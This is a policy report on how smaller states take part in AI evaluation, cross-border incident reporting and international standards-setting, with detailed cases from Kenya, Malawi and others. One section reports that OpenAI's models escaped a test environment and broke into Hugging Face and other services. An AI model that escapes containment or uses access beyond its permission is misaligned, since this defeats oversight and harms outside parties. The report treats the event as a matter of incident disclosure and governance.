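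Smaller states that leave the most dangerous tests to institutes elsewhere depend on what those institutes choose to share. An institute can safely announce that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, but publishing the questions and the model's best answers would give attackers the same help. Publishing the details of a successful jailbreak would let others copy it until the developer fixed the weakness.

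Publishing questions also spoils the test, because a future model may be trained on the questions and answers. Its score would then reflect memorization rather than ability. The network's guidance therefore recommends keeping some questions private.

Canada's institute proposes a compromise called selective disclosure, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Testers would clearly explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test questions and sensitive information about jailbreaks. This is a sensible rule for public reporting, but it doesn't settle what governments should tell each other in private. In February 2026, the network still listed what to share as an open question in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

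Membership therefore gives Kenya a say in how testers work but no clear right to see the most sensitive results. Much of that information comes from arrangements between companies and particular governments, such as Anthropic's promise to give American officials early access to its models.

A country outside the network has even less information. Suppose a foreign institute reports that a new model is good at breaking into industrial control systems. Zambia's power company would learn that the danger exists, but not which of its systems are vulnerable or what to fix first. If the institute tested the model's safeguards only in English, Zambia also could not tell whether they work in Bemba, one of its main languages.

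Institutes could help without publishing anything dangerous. They could privately tell affected countries which defences to strengthen while keeping the method of attack secret. They could also run a private test on another country's national model and return only the scores. Both options require the smaller state to trust the institute, and the second also requires it to hand over its model or give the institute access.

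### India, Southeast Asia and African researchers

Several smaller states might get more help from neighbours than from a network in which all but one member is rich. India has its own AI Safety Institute but does not belong to the network, even though the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu. Hindi and Telugu were among the languages that automated graders handled worst in the agent exercise. In Telugu, one agent kept to the language of the task only about half the time.

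India could supply many more native reviewers. Unlike Kenya, it also has a large supply of subsidised chips, so its institute could run models itself, and perhaps for neighbours such as Nepal and Bangladesh. India would then host other countries' tests, as Singapore does now, and those countries would need similar promises about access and publication.

Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in the network. In the Malay test it ran in 2025, a model sometimes confused Malay with similar languages. The agent exercise did not include Malay, and neither exercise included Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese. Singapore's most useful contribution to its neighbours may be Moonshot, which other governments can download. A Cambodian ministry could add its own questions in Khmer without waiting for the network to choose that language.

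In Africa, researchers have gone further than governments. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, built AfroBench, a test that covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, according to Adan and colleagues. It mostly measures ability rather than safety. Many of its tasks come from English originals, so a low score may partly reflect a poor fit with the language or culture.

These projects also depend on temporary support. IrokoBench, another Masakhane test, drew on five short-term sources of money or computing power. A third, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, which also employed several of the researchers. A company that supports tests of its own product can withdraw that support if it dislikes the results, though this doesn't mean Uhura's results are wrong.

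Two smaller projects avoided this problem. Sunbird, a Ugandan group, used a foundation grant for a study of speech recognition that needed only about 20 hours of chip time. South African universities tested how well models recognise opinions in five southern African languages, using their own computers and paid cloud services. Both were free to publish what they found.

None of the 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied combines a permanent team, dedicated computing power and a multi-year mandate. A regional institute could have all three. The shared cluster planned at the University of Cape Town might provide the computing power, and Masakhane already has many of the language experts. Governments would still have to pay for permanent staff.

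### South Africa's BRICS proposal

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed a different kind of testing body, "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", at a BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026 (Xinhua, *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework*, 2026). BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies.

In the speech, Ramaphosa urged leaders to listen to warnings from the companies that build the most powerful systems. He listed the risks of cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, mass surveillance and, eventually, systems that people may struggle to control. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should face outside checks, audits and government oversight, which he compared with the rules for aircraft,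 medicines, nuclear power and banks. He said technology must never move "beyond our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it".

The proposal came with four other elements:

- principles for meaningful human control
- compulsory reporting of serious incidents
- safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable
- investment in sovereign AI for developing economies at the same time

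The last of these is unusual because Ramaphosa made investment in poorer countries' AI part of the safety plan, rather than asking those countries to choose between building their own AI and supervising it. Some of that investment could pay for testing, since the chips that run a national model can also be used to test one.

A BRICS body would cover 11 countries that don't belong to the evaluation network. They are South Africa, China, India, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Ethiopia, according to The Presidency of South Africa's *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India*. Together they could test models in Arabic, Amharic, Indonesian and Portuguese, which the network's 2025 exercises left out. China's membership could also give testers access to leading Chinese developers, if Beijing told those companies to cooperate.

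The speech leaves open who would do the testing, who would pay for it and which models the body would examine. "Independent" could mean independent of companies but not of governments, and several BRICS states own or fund AI developers. South Africa might find it hard to publish a bad result about a Chinese model if China provided much of the money. American companies would be unlikely to give unreleased models to a body that includes China and Russia, and an American export order like the one in June could forbid it.

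It is also unclear how much support the idea has, since SAnews and Xinhua mention no commitment from other members. Ramaphosa also supported a Chinese AI plan for BRICS, as Patel (2026) reported in *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*. A year earlier, BRICS foreign ministers had called for AI governance under the United Nations, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). A BRICS testing body could feed its results into UN work but could also compete with that work.

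### Would more testing bodies help?

More institutes would almost certainly mean tests in more languages and of more models. They would also produce conflicting results, even if everyone were honest, as already happens within the network. In the agent exercise, Japan's reviewers passed one model on 28 percent of the risky ordinary requests in English, while Australia reported 12 percent for what appears to be the same model and tasks. With only 25 tasks, the difference is four answers, but a headline comparing the percentages would make it look large.

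The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. On those 25 tasks, Japan's human reviewers passed one model 68 percent of the time and the other 28 percent. An AI grader also passed the first 68 percent of the time, but passed the second 72 percent of the time. If the network relied on people and a BRICS body relied on that grader, they could honestly disagree about which model is safer.

Politics would make such disagreements harder to resolve. The US government sees the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence, so it might pay little attention to a BRICS test that found an American model unsafe. The Chinese government could just as easily dismiss an American test of Kimi K3. A smaller state that uses both countries' models would have two sets of results and might have no staff who could tell which was better.

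Separate bodies can still check each other's work if they share some of it. For example, each could put the same few hundred questions to the same open-weight model before testing anything else. If their scores differed, they could exchange the answers to find out whether the cause was the translation, the computing set-up or the grading. Moonshot and the network's language questions are already public, so a BRICS body could start with those. Old public questions are poor evidence about new models, which may have trained on them, but two institutes could still use them to check whether they grade the same answer the same way.

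Sharing staff would also help. Kenya's four testers know how the network grades answers in Kiswahili, which people also speak in Tanzania and Uganda. Having them train colleagues in those countries would probably improve testing more than creating another body that would compete for the same few experts.

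## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Joint tests catch some faults before people rely on a model. Other faults appear only in use, and a warning from the first country to find one can protect people elsewhere. For this to work, someone has to notice the harm and the organisation running the system has to record it. The model's developer and a regulator then need to hear about it, and someone has to warn other governments.

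### A wrong dose in Chichewa

Suppose Malawi's health ministry runs a Chichewa chatbot for parents that a local team built by fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model. A mother asks how much paracetamol syrup to give her baby, and the chatbot replies with an adult dose. The table compares this case with the same failure in a chatbot that uses a foreign company's model through an API.

| Step | Adapted open-weight model | Foreign API service |
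|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | A parent or nurse must see that the dose is wrong and connect it to the chatbot | The same |
| The ministry records it | It has the conversation if it chose to keep logs | The same, and the provider may also have a copy for a limited time |
| The developer hears | The developer probably doesn't know that the ministry uses its model | The ministry is a customer and can complain |
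| A regulator hears | Depends on Malawi's rules | Depends on Malawi's rules and on those where the provider operates |
| Other countries hear | Nobody has a full list of projects built on the model | The provider knows its customers and could warn them |
| Someone fixes it | The ministry can correct its own copy, but not anyone else's | The provider can correct the model for everyone at once |

Both versions could fail at the first step, because if the baby fell ill, a nurse might treat the overdose without asking where the advice came from. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this as an attribution problem, in which people see the harm but don't recognise it as an AI failure.

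When the model is built on open weights, reporting is most likely to break down after the ministry has recorded the problem. Its engineers should first put the same question to the original model. If that model gives the right dose, the fine-tuning probably caused the error and the ministry has to fix it. If the original model also gets it wrong, other projects built on it may have the same fault. The ministry couldn't warn them all, because many national projects don't disclose their base model. The most urgent warning would go to Zambia and Mozambique, where people also speak Chichewa.

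An API provider can more easily spread a warning, but it may not notice the fault on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's search for abuse found one person in rural Bangladesh who had used 29 accounts to produce at least 300 fake news stories in Bengali. Such a search would probably miss a mother's conversation about paracetamol, because nothing in it is suspicious. The provider would also need someone who reads Chichewa to confirm that a correction worked.

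### The OECD's common form

If the ministry decided to report the error, it could use a form designed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible questions from four existing systems to 29, of which only seven are compulsory.

| Required field | What the ministry could write |
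|---|---|
| Title | Health chatbot gave an adult dose for a baby |
| Description | What the mother asked, what the chatbot answered and what happened next |
| The AI system's link to the incident | Direct cause or contributing factor, chosen from a list |
| Submitter | An official's role and contact details |
| Supporting material | The conversation, with personal details removed |
| Severity | A hazard if nobody gave the dose, or an incident or serious incident if the baby was harmed |
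| Type of harm | Physical |

The OECD defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations, and damage to property or the environment. It defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If a pharmacist stopped the mother in time, the ministry could still report the chatbot's answer as a hazard.

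The country, the date, the AI system's name, its developer and the steps to reproduce the failure are all optional. There is no field for language or base model, though an official could mention them in the description. A report with all seven required fields completed could still be useless to a Zambian ministry trying to find out whether its own chatbot has the same fault.

A short form has advantages, since a nurse or parent may not know which model a chatbot uses. Perset and colleagues let countries make more fields compulsory. A smaller state could require reports from ministries to include the language, the base model and the exact question, which the ministry should know.

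It is unclear how many governments use the form. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it but name none that has adopted it. The experts they thank include people from India, Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, but none is listed as representing an African country.

Its first planned use was in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news reports. When the OECD wrote its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it was still developing a way for the public to submit cases.

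The form also has no instructions for what to do with a completed report. One of its four sources, the OECD's portal for product recalls, comes closer to a warning system. It gathers official recall notices from 47 jurisdictions, so an authority in one country can see that another has withdrawn a faulty heater or toy. Zambia could use a similar portal for AI to find out that Malawi had switched off a chatbot, and why.

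### Who must report to whom

The main laws on incidents involving advanced models direct reports to authorities in the United States and Europe.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
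| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay (a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm) |

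None of these laws gives a lower-income government a right to see the reports. California can pass them to its governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and it exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary once a year. A ministry in Lilongwe could read the summary, but it might come out many months after an incident.

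A report of the wrong dose would probably not reach these authorities in any case. SB 53 covers events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which it defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. One poisoned child would not meet that definition. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or serious harm to someone's health, but it is less clear that harm in Malawi would count.

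The base models used in national projects are also often too small to trigger reporting duties. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on which Latam-GPT builds took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ (estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens). Neither law would require Meta to report a failure that began in that model, unless the European Commission decided that it posed a systemic risk despite being below the threshold.

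Some smaller states impose their own reporting duties. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of a serious incident and to fix, suspend or withdraw the system. Organisations that use the system, such as a hospital whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, must record the incident and report it promptly.

Kenya's narrower data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the data commissioner about a serious breach of personal data. It would cover a chatbot that leaked a patient's record, but not one that gave the patient bad advice. South Africa's BRICS proposal included compulsory reporting of serious incidents, but it was made in a speech and is not binding.

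A national duty to report AI incidents helps most with failures within the country. Vietnam's government can use its law to find out what went wrong in a Vietnamese hospital, but the law can't require Malawi to tell Vietnam about a fault in a model that both countries use.

### What public databases miss

Governments outside these legal channels can search public databases, which get most of their cases from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists five filters a case must pass. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the database must pick it up, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

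Small disadvantages at each filter compound quickly. As an invented example, suppose each of the five filters lets through 80 percent of cases in a rich English-speaking country and 50 percent in another country. The database would then contain 33 percent (0.8⁵) of the first country's cases but only 3 percent (0.5⁵) of the second's. If both countries had the same number of incidents, the first would appear to have about ten times as many.

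The counts that researchers have published point the same way:

- Three countries account for 60 percent of the incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In the separate AI Incident Database, most cases involve American companies' systems, and the top sources are American and European newspapers.
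- *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that the AI Incident Database's reports come almost exclusively from media in English.
- *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) collected 42,853 news articles about AI. Nigeria supplied 936, South Africa 484, Kenya 235 and Uganda 38. Together that is about 4 percent, while India alone supplied almost 12 percent.

The last of these is a sample of news about AI in general, and the totals partly reflect which outlets the researchers chose. The search also used English keywords, so it might have missed an article in Luganda. Still, databases that rely on journalists will contain few incidents from a country where journalists write little about AI.

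Other research inherits the same gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies told investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children but didn't record where they happened. It notes that slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event for a journalist to report.

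Even trends over time are hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks which risks are getting more or less coverage relative to others. A risk's relative coverage could fall because the risk had become rarer or because editors had lost interest in it.

A health ministry that finds no reports about medical chatbots in its language shouldn't be reassured, because incidents may have gone unrecorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* proposes that United Nations bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union lead work on common reporting rules that include developing countries. Such rules could help countries share records, but they wouldn't help a mother in Malawi if her clinic never recorded the incident.

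Recruiting more contributors may be a cheaper improvement. *From Incidents to Insights* finds that one person often submits many of the reports on an incident. A few volunteers who read the news in Chichewa, Hausa or Bengali could therefore noticeably widen a database's coverage.

### OpenAI's July disclosure

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The affected companies learned of it in different ways, and the public heard about it in stages.

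Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it in the week before 21 July, before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed their role on 21 July. By then the two companies were investigating together, and OpenAI had reported a previously unknown flaw in a program to its maker. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also posted about the incident on social media.

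On 28 July OpenAI said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. The next day it said that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. Fuller technical reports followed on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

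In its July posts, OpenAI does not name any government among those it told, though it may have informed some privately. It is unclear whether California's law required a report, because nobody appears to have been hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, is one example of how the news spread. On 31 July, its computer emergency team published a summary for Thai readers, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), ten days after OpenAI's first post and three days after the update on other affected services. The summary doesn't show whether OpenAI had also contacted Thailand directly, but ThaiCERT needed no special access to relay the public posts.

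This worked reasonably well because OpenAI chose to publish and a Thai team was watching. Many countries already have computer emergency teams that exchange warnings about software flaws, so adding AI incidents to their work would be easier than creating a new institution. But these teams are better suited to handling security breaches than cases like an AI system giving the wrong drug dose in Chichewa, which a health regulator would understand better.

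A public post also reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. If a future incident exposed a flaw in software that Thai hospitals used, Thailand would need a private warning before the announcement. OpenAI gave such warnings to the companies whose products or accounts were involved. A government whose hospitals used the same software would have to rely on the vendor for a warning.

### Kenya and Anthropic's threat report

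Anthropic's September threat report, which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, includes a case involving Kenya. One person used Claude to write posts for X in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election.

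Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. It judged that the campaign was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition" but couldn't identify the organisation behind it. The same person had used the same method to advertise shops, which suggests that a hired marketing agency ran the campaign. The campaign apparently didn't reach real people beyond its own network of fake accounts and local influencers.

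The discovery began when OpenAI saw someone return to its platform after earlier misuse and tipped off Anthropic. Anthropic investigated, removed the account and the organisation it belonged to, and set up ways to detect similar activity. This is an encouraging sign that the two companies, though fierce competitors, can share a warning when they have a reason to.

Anthropic says that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" but doesn't say whether it told Kenyan authorities. An allAfrica article shows that the Kenyan press had the story by 11 September, the day after the report came out.

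There may have been a good reason not to warn the government first. The people behind a campaign that helped the ruling side could have had allies in government, and a private warning might have given them time to hide evidence. An electoral commission or a data protection office might be a safer contact than a ministry. Smaller states could name such a contact in advance, so that a company doesn't have to guess whom to trust.

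On 22 September, 12 days after the report, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York. It covers training, research, AI in public services, and safety and evaluation, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Kenyan law will govern any government data used in joint projects. Diarra's *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (2026) reports that the declaration comes with no funding.

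Whitehead (2026) noted in the headline of *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* how close together the report and the declaration came, but there is little evidence that the report led to the declaration. Kenya was already planning a wider African initiative on AI safety. Five days before the signing, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that talks on the subject had gained momentum after Kenya's president met President Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi.

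The timing shows that an embarrassing report needn't end cooperation. Capital FM's list of subjects doesn't mention incident reporting, but the declaration allows individual ministries to agree specific programmes with Anthropic. A ministry could use such an agreement to require the company to notify it within a fixed number of days of finding a serious fault or misuse that affects Kenyans. In return, the ministry could promise to report bad Kiswahili answers to the company.

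### Why a government might stay silent

The best reason for a smaller state to report an incident is to get help. The developer can investigate a fault that a ministry's own engineers don't understand, and a foreign institute may have seen it before. Malawi, for example, would also benefit if Zambia responded to its report by sharing incidents of its own. But a government that reports an incident faces embarrassment immediately and may never get these benefits.

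That embarrassment is greater when the government owns the project. A minister can blame a foreign company if its chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but when the model has a national name, the same government may fund it, operate it and be responsible for investigating it. Governments that built a model partly for national standing have the most to lose by admitting that its advice poisoned someone.

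Some incidents also reveal what the state itself is doing. Anthropic's report describes a consultant for Mali's national security authorities who used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the surveillance operations in the report. Mali's authorities had no reason to report this use of Claude, even though the system could harm far more people than a faulty health chatbot.

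The case also gives governments that want to hide their activities a reason to prefer open-weight models. Anthropic could see the consultant's work because it passed through the company's computers. If the consultant had run a downloaded model on a machine in Bamako, no provider would have seen the work.

Victims may want secrecy too. In another case, Russian-linked hackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority, and Anthropic described the theft without naming the country. That spares the government some embarrassment and may make it more willing to cooperate, but citizens who read the report can't tell whether their records were stolen.

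*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers whether reporters should be anonymous and whether a regulator should receive the reports. In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

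Smaller states could have AI incident reports sent to a university or regional research group that neither funds nor regulates national models. A nurse in Malawi could then report that a government health chatbot had recommended the wrong dose without publicly accusing her own ministry. Hiding which country the report came from would be harder, since a report about a chatbot in Chichewa would almost certainly come from Malawi or one of its neighbours.

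## Setting international standards amid rival blocs

A warning about a faulty chatbot in Malawi helps Zambia only if officials in both countries describe models, harms and severity in the same terms. Common standards provide those terms and agreed ways to test and document AI systems. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them. Smaller states can influence standards by voting at the United Nations, sitting on technical committees, copying another country's law, setting conditions on what they buy, or joining a bloc.

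### What influence costs

Voting at the UN costs least, because nearly every government already has diplomats in New York. But General Assembly resolutions on AI aren't binding, and states often adopt them by consensus, so a country that negotiates the wording has more influence than one that only votes. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Spain and Costa Rica led many months of talks before the Assembly set up an AI dialogue and a scientific panel in August 2025. A small foreign ministry can lead such talks if it can spare a good negotiator for most of a year.

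Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, warn that visas and high prices will keep people away from the 2027 AI summit in Geneva unless the organisers support them.

Technical committees write most of the detail in standards. In the main international committee on AI, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly, each participating country has one vote. Drafts take years, and a country needs someone to read them. If it hired one engineer for $30,000 a year and paid for two trips at $5,000 each, the total of $40,000 would be slightly less than the price of one installed H100 chip.

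Some standards committees exclude most smaller states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that European standards bodies recently approved the first standard from the committee that supports the EU's AI Act. Türkiye and Serbia can vote as members of those bodies, but Kenya can't, even though a Kenyan company may need to meet the standard to sell in Europe.

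Copying a foreign law takes a few lawyers and several months, and each copy helps make the original a global default. But the country that copies it has no say in later changes. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, so a country that had copied them would have had to either enforce them before Europe did or amend its own law. Enforcing the law also takes permanent staff, as Kenya's data protection office found when it received thousands of complaints.

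A ministry can set conditions in its contracts without a new law, though it needs a lawyer to write them and someone to check the results. The computing can be very cheap, at about $60 for the evaluation network's Kiswahili questions. A supplier might ignore one small customer but would find it harder to refuse ten governments with the same clause. Suppliers would also gain, because common evaluation methods would spare developers from paying for the same certification several times, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out.

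Joining a bloc can bring membership fees as well as political obligations. WAICO will base its members' annual contributions on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries, according to Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, has not yet set the amounts. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

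### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It brought all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities. He also called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries.

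The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report there. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has 40 members from all five UN regions. The panel reported that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind.

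The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That limits the report's direct effect, but a government without its own testers still gets a free scientific summary that neither the United States nor China controls.

The Dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

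### WAICO

On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. Eight more countries soon followed, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. All but five of these 37 (China, Russia, Brazil, Oman and Brunei) are smaller states.

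Of the new blocs, WAICO has the most direct role in standards. Its agreement tasks it with aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether this will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

The voting rules give smaller states some protection. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 37 ratified the agreement and voted, a decision would need 25 votes, so the 13 African members could block it by voting together. They would have less influence over the Secretariat, which prepares the work and is based in Shanghai.

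However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members would then be enough for a quorum, and they could make decisions before most signatories had joined. In November 2026, when there were 38 founding members, China became the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A smaller state that wants a say in WAICO's first rules has a reason to ratify early.

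### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with a non-binding declaration, to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new members joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, told the news agency IANS that the coalition wants "tangible projects". IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) lists a $50 million package for an AI logistics system in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July in which several policy experts doubted what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. According to their summary, many signatories wanted reassurance after the government's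 hold on Fable 5 that they would keep access to American frontier models.

The same experts also criticized WAICO as mostly an exercise in appearances, which may prove right. They said it had few African participants, but ten of its 29 original signatories are African.

### The call for control of frontier models

Finland and Norway led a short public statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September 2026, just before the leaders' week at the UN. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy frontier models. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international body that could write standards, help check compliance and call governments together when models pass certain capability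 levels.

The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Five of the 20 are smaller states: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). By October more than 30 countries had signed, most of them European, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026).

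OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined governments in signing a declaration in Paris on 10 November. The companies promised mechanisms to shut their systems down, but the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked strong means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The governments named by Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, are all from rich countries: Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands.

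### What the texts promise and who signed them

| Initiative | Safety | Access | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue | A forum to discuss safe AI, excluding military uses | Discussion of gaps in developing countries' skills and infrastructure | Aims to make national rules compatible, not to replace them |
| WAICO | Members address risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy civilian AI | Training, joint research, open-source work and a platform that matches suppliers with buyers | Respect for each country's sovereignty, in a statement issued at the launch conference |
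| Pax Silica | Secure supply chains, with no known duty to test models | Partnership along the technology supply chain | Non-binding, and members can help set priorities |
| Finland–Norway call | Mandatory testing, independent evaluation and shared incident reports | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | No mention of it, but support for an institution that could help verify compliance |

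These commitments overlap less than their similar wording suggests. WAICO's agreement mentions safety among its purposes, but SESEC lists its three work priorities as building capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. A new member could expect help buying or building AI well before any common safety test. In the Finland–Norway call, by contrast, "access" includes access to evaluation.

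Several smaller states joined more than one initiative. The next table covers WAICO's 37 signatories, the ten members that joined Pax Silica in June and the countries that signed the Finland–Norway call at its launch.

| Smaller states | WAICO | Pax Silica | Finland–Norway call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya, South Africa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Argentina, El Salvador | No | Yes | No |
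| Moldova, Türkiye | No | No | Yes |
| 29 others, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Zambia | Yes | No | No |

Kazakhstan has practical reasons to join groups led by both blocs, because it relies on American chips and Chinese technical help. Its minister for AI signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica in Washington. Kenya also belongs to the evaluation network, so it will hear how American, European and Chinese officials each want to test AI.

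Neither bloc has so far forced its members to choose. That could change if Washington or Beijing began to require particular technical standards in return for chips or money. For now, countries that belong to several groups are well placed to notice when two groups are writing incompatible rules for the same thing.

### How smaller states help

The most common argument for including smaller states is legitimacy. Other countries can easily dismiss rules written by a few rich ones, and China told the UN in 2025 that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". That objection is much weaker when the presidents of Kenya and South Africa ask for mandatory testing. Legitimacy doesn't make anyone comply, but most countries aren't rich, and a standard works better when more countries use it.

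People in smaller states also know things that a standards committee in Geneva or Brussels may miss. Komaitis gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who finds a risk, in a local language or public service, that a tester in Silicon Valley overlooks. In his view, sovereignty should include the ability to understand AI's benefits and harms and decide which risks to accept. A government can't do this if all its evidence comes from the company selling the product.

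He takes internet security as his model. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own response teams, with no central authority running them. From 1990, a forum called FIRST helped the teams exchange information. He accepts that AI is different because a few companies control the most advanced systems. A response team could examine the Morris worm on its own machines, but it can study a closed model only as far as the owner permits.

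The panel found that countries are divided by their ability to govern AI as well as by their access to it. Money for "capacity" could therefore pay for testers as well as data centres, which is another reason not to treat development and safety as opposites.

### Costa Rica's plan for 2027

The most practical proposal at the Geneva Dialogue came from Costa Rica, which wants "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. The aim is to let different national rules work together without making them identical. The World Bank moved Costa Rica into its high-income group in 2025, so it isn't a smaller state in the sense used here, but its plan would suit countries that are. Chatham House lists five parts, and governments could build each on something that already exists:

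- **Shared terminology.** The OECD has already defined an AI "incident" and a "hazard".
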